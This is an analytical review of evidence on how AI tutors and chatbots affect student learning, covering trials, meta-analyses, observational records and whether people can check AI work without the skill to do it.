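The largest gain came from an AI tutor designed for a very narrow job. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared it with active learning, in which students work on problems with classmates before the lecturer explains. According to The Hechinger Report, the participants were fewer than 200 Harvard undergraduates in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023. Each student had one lesson in class and another with the tutor in their dormitory, in random order. On a test straight after the lesson, students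 had learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

The two lessons were unusually well matched. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that students did the same activities in both and that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes prepared for the class. The tutor encouraged students to attempt a problem before it revealed the answer. A likely reason for the gain is that students got the feedback individually and at their own pace.

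But the tutor replaced a lesson students would otherwise have attended, so the trial could not show whether they would study less once a tutor was always available. It also did not test what they remembered at the end of term. Kestin cautioned against treating the result as a reason to replace in-person teaching.

### A course tutor at Maryland

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a semester-long trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from science to the humanities. The AI tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials each instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of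 them would offer the tool.

Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Students also viewed fewer pages on the course website (by 0.37 SD), were active there on fewer days (0.51 SD) and took part less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (0.90 SD). The drop in activity was similar in the full sample, which also included groups of similar courses. The estimated drop in grades ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 SD across the samples, with the clearest evidence in sections of the same course. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

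These estimates are less certain than the number of students suggests, because the researchers randomised instructors rather than students. Suppose that average grades in sections of the same course typically vary by 0.3 SD between instructors, because some mark more harshly. Chance alone could then produce a gap of about 0.2 SD in either direction with 15 instructors on each side, and nearly 0.4 SD with five. The 0.37 SD figure comes from only some of the 30 instructors, so a few harsh markers could have affected it considerably.

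Final grades also measure more than unaided performance. If a course gives credit for quizzes and discussion, students who skip them lose marks even if they know the material. Instructors who had the tutor may also have changed their courses, for example by setting fewer online activities, which would reduce participation even if no student chose to do less. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tutor failed to raise grades than that it made students learn less.

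Homework scores did not rise either, unlike the practice scores of the Turkish students with GPT Base. But Maryland students who wanted to copy answers could use ChatGPT with or without the course tutor, so the trial estimates the effect of adding an official tutor, not of AI as a whole.

### How a good tutor can lower learning

Liu, Sweet and colleagues suspect that the tutor displaced other study. Suppose a student spends five hours a week on reading, quizzes and discussion, and learns 10 units an hour, or 50 in total. With an AI tutor, the student learns 15 units an hour. If the student spends one hour with the tutor and, feeling well prepared, drops two hours of other study, the total falls to 15 + 30 = 45, even though the hour with the tutor adds 50 per cent more than an hour of other study. The tutor raises total learning only if each hour with it replaces less than an hour and a half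 of other study.

This student has also gained a free hour. Giving up 5 units for it may be sensible, or it may be a mistake if the student wrongly believes that nothing was lost. The Turkish students who overestimated how much GPT Tutor had helped them made a similar mistake.

In the Maryland survey, students who used the tutor were more likely than classmates who did not to say that they asked their instructor fewer questions and sent fewer messages. This is weak evidence that the tutor replaced contact with instructors, because students chose whether to use it.

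AI help does not always displace students' own effort. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students used a textbook to prepare for an exam, with a reward for good results. Some also had an AI tutor throughout, and others could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD without reducing students' reading effort. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first, which is evidence against the idea that students always need to struggle alone before getting help. However, preparing for one rewarded exam tests self-control for much less time than a semester does.

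*Let's Chat*, by Meyer, Page and colleagues, tested an older kind of chatbot that sent messages to undergraduates in large courses but did not generate its own text. The chatbot raised final grades and led students to make more use of tutoring and other academic support.

### A tutor that students rarely asked

Most American schools cannot afford a human tutor for every struggling pupil. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, built an AI tutor called Khanmigo partly to fill that gap. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

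Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had a remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes scheduled each day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo. The other grades continued as before, with teachers, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software. There were 53 randomised groups, 28 with the programme and 25 without. The table shows the effect on a standard mathematics test, measured in standard deviations of the scores of all pupils in the schools.

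| School year | Practice per pupil in the programme | Effect on test score (SD) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.7 hours | +0.02 | −0.05 to +0.09 |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 hours | +0.08 | 0.00 to +0.16 |
| Both years | – | +0.06 | −0.01 to +0.13 |

The gain was larger in the year with more practice, but the difference between the years could be due to chance. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a higher gain of 0.14 SD in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The researchers calculated it by adjusting for pupils who had left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved. If those pupils kept some of the benefit after leaving, 0.14 SD is too high.

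The AI tutor may have contributed little. Scores rose by about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI found 0.005 SD per hour on average, and up to 0.009 in classrooms where pupils mastered the most skills for the time they practised. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more. After accounting for skills mastered, the researchers found no greater improvement among pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this comparison cannot rule out a benefit from chatting.

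Records from the second year show that pupils rarely asked for help. Although 96 per cent messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil did so in 14 per cent of exercise sessions, and in 17 per cent of sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. Most of the rest were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". Even if messaging Khanmigo doubled what a pupil learned in a session, as the Harvard tutor doubled what students learned in a lesson, a pupil who messaged it in 14 per cent of sessions would learn only 14 per cent more overall.

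In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically, but pupils messaged it no more often than before. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same county, some of whom had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the gain on a short test a week later was small and could have been due to chance.

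*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. When children worked alone, nearly half never used it, despite having time set aside, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from human tutors raised average use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve reading results, perhaps because the increase was too small.

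Pupils in Tennessee who ignored the tutor still did the exercises, because the school had set aside time and a teacher was in the room. University students usually have to organise their own study. This difference could explain why a rarely used tutor did no harm in Tennessee while students at Maryland became less active, although the trials also differed in the students' ages, subjects and tests.

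### Choosing the next problem

Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve the choice of practice problems rather than the tutor's conversation with students. They ran a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

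The algorithm estimates what a student can do at the start, how far they could get and how fast they learn. It updates these estimates after each problem, using an AI model's count of serious attempts and its rating of the student's questions to the tutor. It then simulates many sequences of problems and picks the next problem from the sequence with the best predicted result.

Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices. Those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher (margin of error about 0.02 to 0.28). The benefit was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, based on how much pupils improve in a year on general tests. That conversion works poorly for a new subject, because scores on new material rise much faster. The Middlebury students without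 AI, for example, gained about 1 SD in a single session.

The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalised sequences spent longer on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues conclude that greater engagement produced the gain. Harder problems may explain part of the gain, because students with personalised sequences also got harder problems on average, and the main evidence that difficulty was not the cause comes from a pilot that analysed only 28 students.

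The trial shows that software can raise unaided performance by giving students more suitable work, but it did not test whether the AI tutor helped, since both groups had one. The students were also unusually motivated. The Hechinger Report notes that all of them had volunteered and could earn a certificate to use in college applications. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were not comparable with the rest. Dropout was similar in the two groups.

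### The retracted meta-analysis

Single trials have produced conflicting results, so many researchers have turned to meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. The best-known example appeared in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD. A gain that large would move an average student to about the 81st percentile and is nearly three times the average effect of human tutoring, which Oreopoulos and Low put at roughly 0.3 SD. Researchers cited the study more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

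The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026. GovTech reports that the notice mentioned only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". An earlier critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, describes numerous errors in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. After two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had resolved nothing, the critics asked the journal to consider retraction.

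The underlying studies also had a problem that correcting the arithmetic would not have fixed. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and another one, and found that in most of them, the teaching that students received with and without ChatGPT was not otherwise comparable. If one class gets a chatbot, new exercises and extra feedback while the other gets its usual lectures, nobody can tell how much of any difference in results came from the chatbot. Kestin's trial avoided much of this problem by using the same activities in both lessons.

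### What publication bias does to an average

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a clear effect, and this publication bias raises the average effect in published studies. The bias is worst when studies are small. Writing before the retraction, Chung and colleagues cited Wang and Fan's average as evidence that ChatGPT helps, but noted that a typical study in it had about 36 students per group. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, a study of that size would have to find an effect of at least 0.47 SD for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Only about one in eight such studies would find an effect that large, by chance. If journals published only those studies, the average published effect would be 0.59 SD, about three times the true effect.

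Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, found a distortion of about this size. They gathered 1,840 results from the studies behind 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Adjusting for it reduced the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure. The true average plausibly lies between 0 and 0.32 SD, so AI may not improve learning on average.

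Effects also vary widely around the average. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could lie between −1.5 and +1.9 SD. If effects followed a bell curve of that width, AI would lower scores in about 40 per cent of settings. They looked for kinds of study in which AI consistently helped and found none. The average covers older teaching software as well as chatbots, though results from before and after 2023 were similar.

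Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the quality of this research. Patrick O'Neill audited a sample of meta-analyses and found that none had checked adequately for publication bias, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

Meta-analyses of single subjects give less alarming but still uncertain results. In mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which is updated as new studies appear, estimates that generative AI has an average effect of 0.50 SD, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.72 SD. The estimate allows for possible publication bias, though the analysis found little sign of it. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a smaller average effect, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD depending on which single study was left out, and no sign of publication bias.

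Even an unbiased average would depend on what the studies counted as learning. Lawson and colleagues found that the meta-analyses they examined had counted several kinds of outcome as learning. In Turkey, GPT Base raised students' scores by 48 per cent in practice, when they could use it, and lowered them by 17 per cent on the exam, when they could not. The same experiment could therefore enter a meta-analysis as a large benefit or as a harm, depending on which score was used.

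## Records of students who chose their own AI use

Schools and software companies keep records, some going back years, on many students who decide for themselves how to use AI at home. Students who take up AI may differ from those who don't, so researchers need comparisons that account for those differences.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, about 90 per cent of the secondary students there. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of records per student, from September 2022 to June 2025. These included scores on monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and the time between opening and submitting an assignment. In a survey at the end of the period, students reported the month they first used generative AI. Hardly any had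 used it in 2022, but about 80 per cent had by June 2025.

Because students started using AI at different times (staggered adoption), the researchers could use difference-in-differences. For the students who started in a given month, they measured how scores changed afterwards and subtracted the change over the same period among students who never started. Suppose the starters' average falls from 100 to 85, while the others' falls from 100 to 98 because the exams got harder. The estimated effect of AI is then −13, not −15. The method assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI, even if one group was stronger than the other. In the ten months before students started, the two groups' exam scores did move together, and differed by only about 0.2 per cent.

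Six to ten months after starting to use AI, students scored 18 per cent higher on homework and 20 per cent lower on the monthly exams. Their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The exam loss grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think it grew over time because students needed time to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose chatbots, and meanwhile missed more and more of the material.

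Exam scores fell in all nine subjects, by an average of 27 per cent in the social sciences, about 22 per cent in science and mathematics, 17 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. Scores fell by about 5 per cent among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week, and by about 30 per cent among those who reported five hours or more. They fell by 24 per cent for the top third of students and 16 per cent for the bottom third. The drop was 24 per cent in grades 7 to 9 and 17 per cent among older students, who teachers said did more of their work under supervision.

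### Two entrance exams

Students in the county also sit the Zhongkao at the end of grade 9, which determines which high school they can enter, and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12, which decides college admission. The researchers estimate that in June 2025, AI users scored about 7 per cent lower on both exams than they would have without AI. For students who had started using AI two or more years earlier, the estimated drop was 24 per cent on the Zhongkao and 18 per cent on the Gaokao. These larger figures apply only to this small group, though *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the study, at one point presents them as the decline for students overall.

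Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to what the exams cover. Monthly exams test recent lessons, while entrance exams test several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material without it. If this is right, the average loss on entrance exams will grow as more students spend years using AI, and short experiments will miss much of the harm.

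But recent starters may never lose as much as the first ones did. The 18 and 24 per cent losses come entirely from people who started when losses were largest. Students who had been using AI for five months had lost about 25 per cent on monthly exams in early 2023, but about 16 per cent in June 2025. The loss also shrank over time among students who had all started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain the decline. Students or teachers may have adapted, or the AI tools may have become better at explaining.

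### Students who kept working

Nobody watched these students do their homework, but the records suggest that most of them had AI do it. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished assignments in less than 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone who did not use AI. They got high homework scores and very low exam scores, as one would expect if they delegated the work. Half of the users took less than 45 minutes, which Strömberg and colleagues count as delegating the whole assignment.

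The remaining fifth spent as long on homework as students without AI and did about as well in exams. They probably did use AI on their homework, since they scored higher on it than non-users who took the same time. The essay quotes a Google researcher who concluded that AI users do at least as well as others after accounting for study time. However, AI does much of its harm by cutting study time, and a comparison at equal study time leaves out that harm.

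The students who kept working also chose to do so. Their earlier exam scores were about average, so they were not simply the most able, but they may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with AI. Making other students spend an hour on each assignment might not give the same result. More than five months after starting, only four AI users ever spent more than 65 minutes per assignment, according to an email from Strömberg that the essay quotes.

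Less homework time cannot easily explain the whole fall in exam scores. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5 to 6 per cent of their total study time, yet their scores fell by 20 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than most study because students practise recalling and using what they know. They add that students who delegate weekend homework probably delegate other schoolwork too, and may then get less out of lessons that build on it. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers have no records of that other schoolwork.

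If the estimates are right, most of these students underinvested by their own standard. They gained less than three hours a week and lost marks on exams that decide where they can study. Their scores fell in all nine subjects, so they were not shifting their effort from some school subjects to others. The records do not show whether they failed to foresee the loss or foresaw it and gave in to temptation. Because their homework scores rose and their exam scores fell gradually, many may not have connected the fall with AI.

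### How far to trust the Chinese results

The main reason for doubt is the size of the effect. A fall of 20 per cent is 1.4 SD here, enough to move an average student to about the bottom 8 per cent. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the economist Gabriel Demombynes calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research, and notes that a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 SD. The 1.4 SD figure may be too low, because it is based on the spread of all the exam scores, including those from after students started using AI. The fall would be about 1.8 SD if measured against the spread in September 2022 among students with records from that month.

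Strömberg and colleagues reply that averages over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in one subject, so the same fall looks bigger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22 per cent, or 0.84 SD. They also point out that the Turkish students with GPT Base lost a similar 17 per cent, but that was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese students' loss. Percentages are a poor way to compare exams, because a gap of 5.4 points is 17 per cent of an average score of 32 but only 7 per cent of an average score of 80.

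The dates are another weakness, since students had to recall when they first used AI. Teachers asked them to check the registration date in their AI apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had reported dates that were too late, scores would have started to fall before the reported month, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower without changing its final size.

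An error in recall would be harder to detect if students misremembered starting to use AI around the time that school began to go badly, because the reported dates would then line up with the fall in scores whatever had caused it. This is unlikely to fully explain the match, because the homework platform logged completion times that students without AI almost never achieved.

Some other event could also have pushed students towards AI and lowered their scores. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving to work in another part of China. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who were not using AI saw their exam average drop by more than 20 per cent within six months. If shocks that large were common, more of these drops would have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when most students had not yet started using AI. Demombynes accepts that such shocks probably played only a small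 part.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, objects that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams themselves, and might have changed them as more students used AI. However, the loss was about 23 per cent on exams with the same questions across the county, and outside experts set and marked the entrance exams.

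The evidence on entrance exams is also weaker because each student sits one only every few years, so the researchers could not check whether AI users' scores had already been falling. As a baseline, they instead used the last monthly exam before a student started using AI. In support, they note that future AI users and non-users had almost identical Zhongkao scores in 2022, and that the subjects with the largest losses were nearly the same on both kinds of exam. When they compared students with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, AI users still did about 5 per cent worse on both entrance exams.

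These replies make it likely that AI lowered exam scores in this county, but they are much weaker evidence that it lowered them by 20 per cent or that students elsewhere would lose as much.

### Word problems and graphs

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems with graph problems in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that serves more than four million students a year. Because they compared types of problem, they did not need to know which students used AI. Word problems are easier to delegate to AI than graph problems, but a general change in students or teaching should have affected both.

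Across 3.2 million attempts, students sped up only on word problems after ChatGPT was released. The table shows the estimated change in time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, over the eleven quarters to autumn 2025.

| Course level | Change in time on word problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No clear change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

Older students do more schoolwork alone and have easier access to AI, which fits the pattern. A separate set of 12.2 million answers from a placement test used by more than 400 American colleges supports the same explanation. Among students who took the test unsupervised, time spent on word problems fell by about 12 per cent relative to graph problems. It did not change among supervised students, so students had not become faster at word problems in general.

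To see whether students had also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at questions that the placement test assigns at random. In supervised sessions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60 per cent of word problems right, that would be a drop to about 53 per cent. This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from about 46 to just under 60 per cent. In unsupervised sessions, the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would take students from 60 to about 74 per cent.

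Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain opposite changes in the two settings. The rise without supervision is good evidence that students used AI during the test, but it does not explain why supervised students did worse. The two changes could have separate causes. For example, students might have become weaker readers after the pandemic, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs, and those without supervision might have used AI to make up for it. The two problem types followed similar trends before ChatGPT, but the records for this part of the study begin only in 2020, so they cannot show what was normal before the pandemic.

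The researchers also could not follow individual students from practice to test, because the practice and test records cover different groups. Neither set of records shows directly who used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The method will become less useful as AI systems learn to operate a browser, because students can then delegate graph problems too.

### Test scores across the United States

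If AI were causing many American students to learn much less, their test scores might fall most where they used it most. Huntington-Klein (2026), in *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, looked for this pattern and did not find it. To estimate how much students used ChatGPT for school, Huntington-Klein compared Google searches for it during term and the summer holidays. In 2023 and 2024, searches were more than 50 per cent higher in term time. This increase varied by area. In the 15 states with data on both, visits to ChatGPT's website closely tracked the searches.

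Huntington-Klein then checked whether a larger term-time rise went with unusually high or low results on 75 high-school tests, after adjusting for each state's usual results and national year-to-year changes. Where the rise was 10 percentage points larger, the share of students who met the standard was 0.05 percentage points higher in mathematics, 0.03 in English and 0.13 in science. All three differences could easily be due to chance. Some results for particular grades were clearer, but all were small, and some were positive while others were negative. If AI had helped some students and harmed others, the shares of students at the top and bottom levels might have changed, but they changed little.

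As a check, Huntington-Klein repeated the analysis for grades 3 to 8 and found no clear relationship. Younger children probably used ChatGPT very little, so a clear relationship among them would have suggested that areas with heavy use were recovering from the pandemic at a different pace from other areas.

However, this method could miss a moderate loss. If an extra 10 per cent of students delegated their homework in the areas with more term-time use, and each lost 0.2 SD in mathematics, about as much as the Turkish students did, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD. The share of students meeting the standard would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for mathematics of about 1 point either way for a typical difference in the term-time rise. If each lost as much as the Chinese students did, 0.84 SD, the share would fall by about 3 points, which should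 be detectable.

The real margin is wider than this, because searches measure delegation badly. A larger term-time rise means schoolwork makes up a larger share of an area's ChatGPT use, but not that students there use it more in total. College students also contribute to the rise, and searches don't show whether a student wants an explanation or an answer. By 2025 the summer dip had disappeared, probably because personal use had grown, so the method can't track students' use any further. It also removes any change that affected every state equally.

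Huntington-Klein had expected to find harm and suggests several reasons for the result. Students may delegate less than people assume, make up for it by studying before important tests, or skip only work that taught them little. Benefits to some students may also offset harm to others.

### How often students delegate

The harm depends on how many students delegate work, and estimates vary greatly. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95 per cent of UK undergraduates used AI and 94 per cent used generative AI to support assessed work. But this support can range from checking an essay's grammar to writing all of it.

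Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, used a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities to estimate how many cheated with generative AI. About two-thirds used the technology, and at least 9 per cent of those used it to cheat, according to Kapoor's interview with Chirikov. Cheating was more common among daily users (26 per cent) than monthly ones (7 per cent), although students inclined to cheat may use AI more. Chirikov considers these figures conservative. The survey used an indirect method to encourage honesty, but students could admit only to uses they knew were banned. A student whose teacher allowed AI could have it write a whole essay without being counted as cheating.

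Direct observation finds much more delegation. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course, where 20 per cent relied heavily on AI for every written assignment. Between 41 and 70 per cent did so for at least one, depending on the measure, and more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. According to FutureEd, the AI company Anthropic has also reported that many college students appear to use its chatbot Claude to get answers. Huntington-Klein describes a study of chat records from a college course on AI. Students who asked for help with concepts or code did better than those who tried to avoid the work, though the students who asked for help may also have been more able or motivated.

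In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Chirikov used course outlines from just before ChatGPT's release to measure how much writing and coding each course required. After the release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses that required more of this work than in courses that required less.

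Grades in these courses rose more where homework counted for more. If students had been learning more, or if better students had moved into these courses, grades should have risen whether they came from homework or from exams. Courses with many oral presentations, which AI does less well, had no such increase. The results suggest that many students submitted AI's work as their own, but they do not show that those students learned less, because Chirikov had no separate measure of skill. The results also come from one university.

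### How the results could all be true

Average scores can change little even when AI users' scores fall a lot. In the Chinese county, AI had lowered the average monthly exam score by an estimated 3.4 per cent by June 2024. Students who had been delegating for six months were losing several times that much, but most students had not yet started. By June 2025, the estimated fall in the average was 9.9 per cent. Huntington-Klein's main results end in 2024, so they may be too early to show a loss that appeared later.

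The tests also measured different things. On ALEKS, performance on word problems fell relative to graph problems. A drop of seven percentage points on word problems would lower the average score on a state test by only 1.4 points if they made up a fifth of the test. A monthly exam in China covers what students have just practised for homework, so students who skip that practice are likely to lose more on it than on a broad test.

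Rising grades in Texas are compatible with falling exam scores in China, where the same students' homework scores rose as their exam scores fell. A survey in which 9 per cent of AI users admit to cheating is also compatible with records in which 81 per cent seem to delegate, because the two groups differed in age, country and year, and many students who delegate do not regard it as cheating or do not admit to it.

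The size of the Chinese loss is harder to reconcile with the American evidence. By early 2025, about 80 per cent of American high-school students reported using AI tools. If each of them had lost 0.84 SD in mathematics, the national average would have fallen by about 0.67 SD, more than twice the pandemic loss of 0.25 SD given in *The 50 Percent Problem*. Such a fall would be hard to miss in national results, so American students have probably lost much less than the Chinese estimate implies. They may delegate fewer assignments or depend less on homework to learn, or the Chinese estimate may be too high.

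## Arguments over whether checking needs the skill of doing

Students who lose a skill to AI, or never build it, may still be able to check AI's work, depending on how much checking a task has in common with doing it. In grammar, checking and doing take almost the same ability, but in formal mathematics people can now confirm a proof they do not understand.

### Knowing what a mistake looks like

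In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) give the simplest argument that checking needs the skill of doing. They point out that the knowledge that lets a person write a grammatical sentence also lets them recognise one, so people with little skill make mistakes and can't see them. For example, someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct will write it, and will also leave it in an AI's draft.

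Kruger and Dunning tested people on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to guess how they ranked. The worst quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. This became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and much of it may be a statistical illusion. If everyone were equally unaware of their rank and guessed the 66th percentile, the average guess in the humour test, the worst quarter would overestimate themselves by about 54 points and the best quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. In the real humour test, the worst quarter overestimated themselves by 46 points.

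Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that chance alone would make the errors of the best and worst quarters equally large, whereas the errors they found were unequal. But the example shows that chance can produce unequal errors if people also tend to rate themselves above average.

*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead of by the exam on which they were judging themselves. The effect shrank but did not disappear. In another study, 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, and only three of them realised it before they saw a video of themselves. Critics answered in The Psychologist that differences in insight explain only a small part of the usual pattern. On a science test described in Fortune (2023), only 16.5 per cent of the lowest-scoring quarter significantly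 overestimated their scores.

However, these studies concern how well people judge themselves, while someone overseeing AI has to judge the AI's work. In the 1999 study, Kruger and Dunning also invited the best and worst quarters of test-takers back several weeks after the grammar test to grade five other people's tests, and the worst quarter graded less accurately. The objection about self-ratings does not apply to this result. But a person checking grammar has only the rules of grammar to go on, so the result may not carry over to tasks that offer another way to check.

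### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a related argument about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. But the operator has had little practice, because the machine does the routine work.

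Bainbridge argued that practical knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom without exercises. The first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand, so they risked deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. Their successors faced never-skilling, which means not getting the practice that builds the skill. Students who delegate their exercises to AI are more like the successors.

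Good supervision takes attention as well as skill. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. People can also copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are. The Turkish students who handed in a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes probably knew enough arithmetic to catch them, but may never have checked.

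Skill may also fail to help when the machine is better than any person. If a computer weighs more factors than a human can, and weighs them faster, the supervisor can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "an impossible task". A student who had done every exercise would face the same difficulty with an AI that outperformed experts.

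Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on studies of operators and of attention, not an experiment. It is most convincing about taking over from automation, because a pilot who has to land the aircraft must be able to fly it. It gives less reason to think that noticing a fault always takes the same skill as preventing one.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,633. Someone who divides by each prime number in turn succeeds only on the 24th division, by 89, which gives 89 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search could take hundreds of millions of divisions, but the check is still one multiplication, which a pupil who has never learned to factorise can do.

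The check works because it covers everything the task asked for. Suppose the task were to split 8,827 into two primes and AI answered 91 × 97. The product is right, but 91 is not prime, since it equals 7 × 13. A pupil who only multiplied would miss this error. Pupils need to know what a prime is to see that a second check is necessary.

Much of what people ask AI for is harder to check than this. A long report may contain 200 factual claims. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, which may be longer than an expert would need to write the report. A reader could check 20 claims at random, but if four of the 200 are wrong, the sample has a 65 per cent chance of missing all four.

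Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to check. An AI's memo might recommend a medicine and give its price, dose and trial results correctly, but leave out that it is dangerous to take with a common blood thinner. To notice the gap, a reader has to work out what the memo should contain, which is a large part of writing it. A checklist can help, but only with omissions that someone has foreseen.

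AI may also do exactly what someone asked when they asked for the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital asks for a schedule with the shortest average wait, and AI puts the quickest appointments first. Anyone can confirm that the average wait has fallen, but noticing that the sickest patients now wait longest takes knowledge of patients, not of scheduling. A nurse who couldn't have written the schedule may therefore see the problem before a programmer does.

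### A proof in 17 million lines

Formal mathematics has the strongest checks of any field. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, with no ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

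The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independently written programs had checked the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran further checks on all 175,187 files and records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

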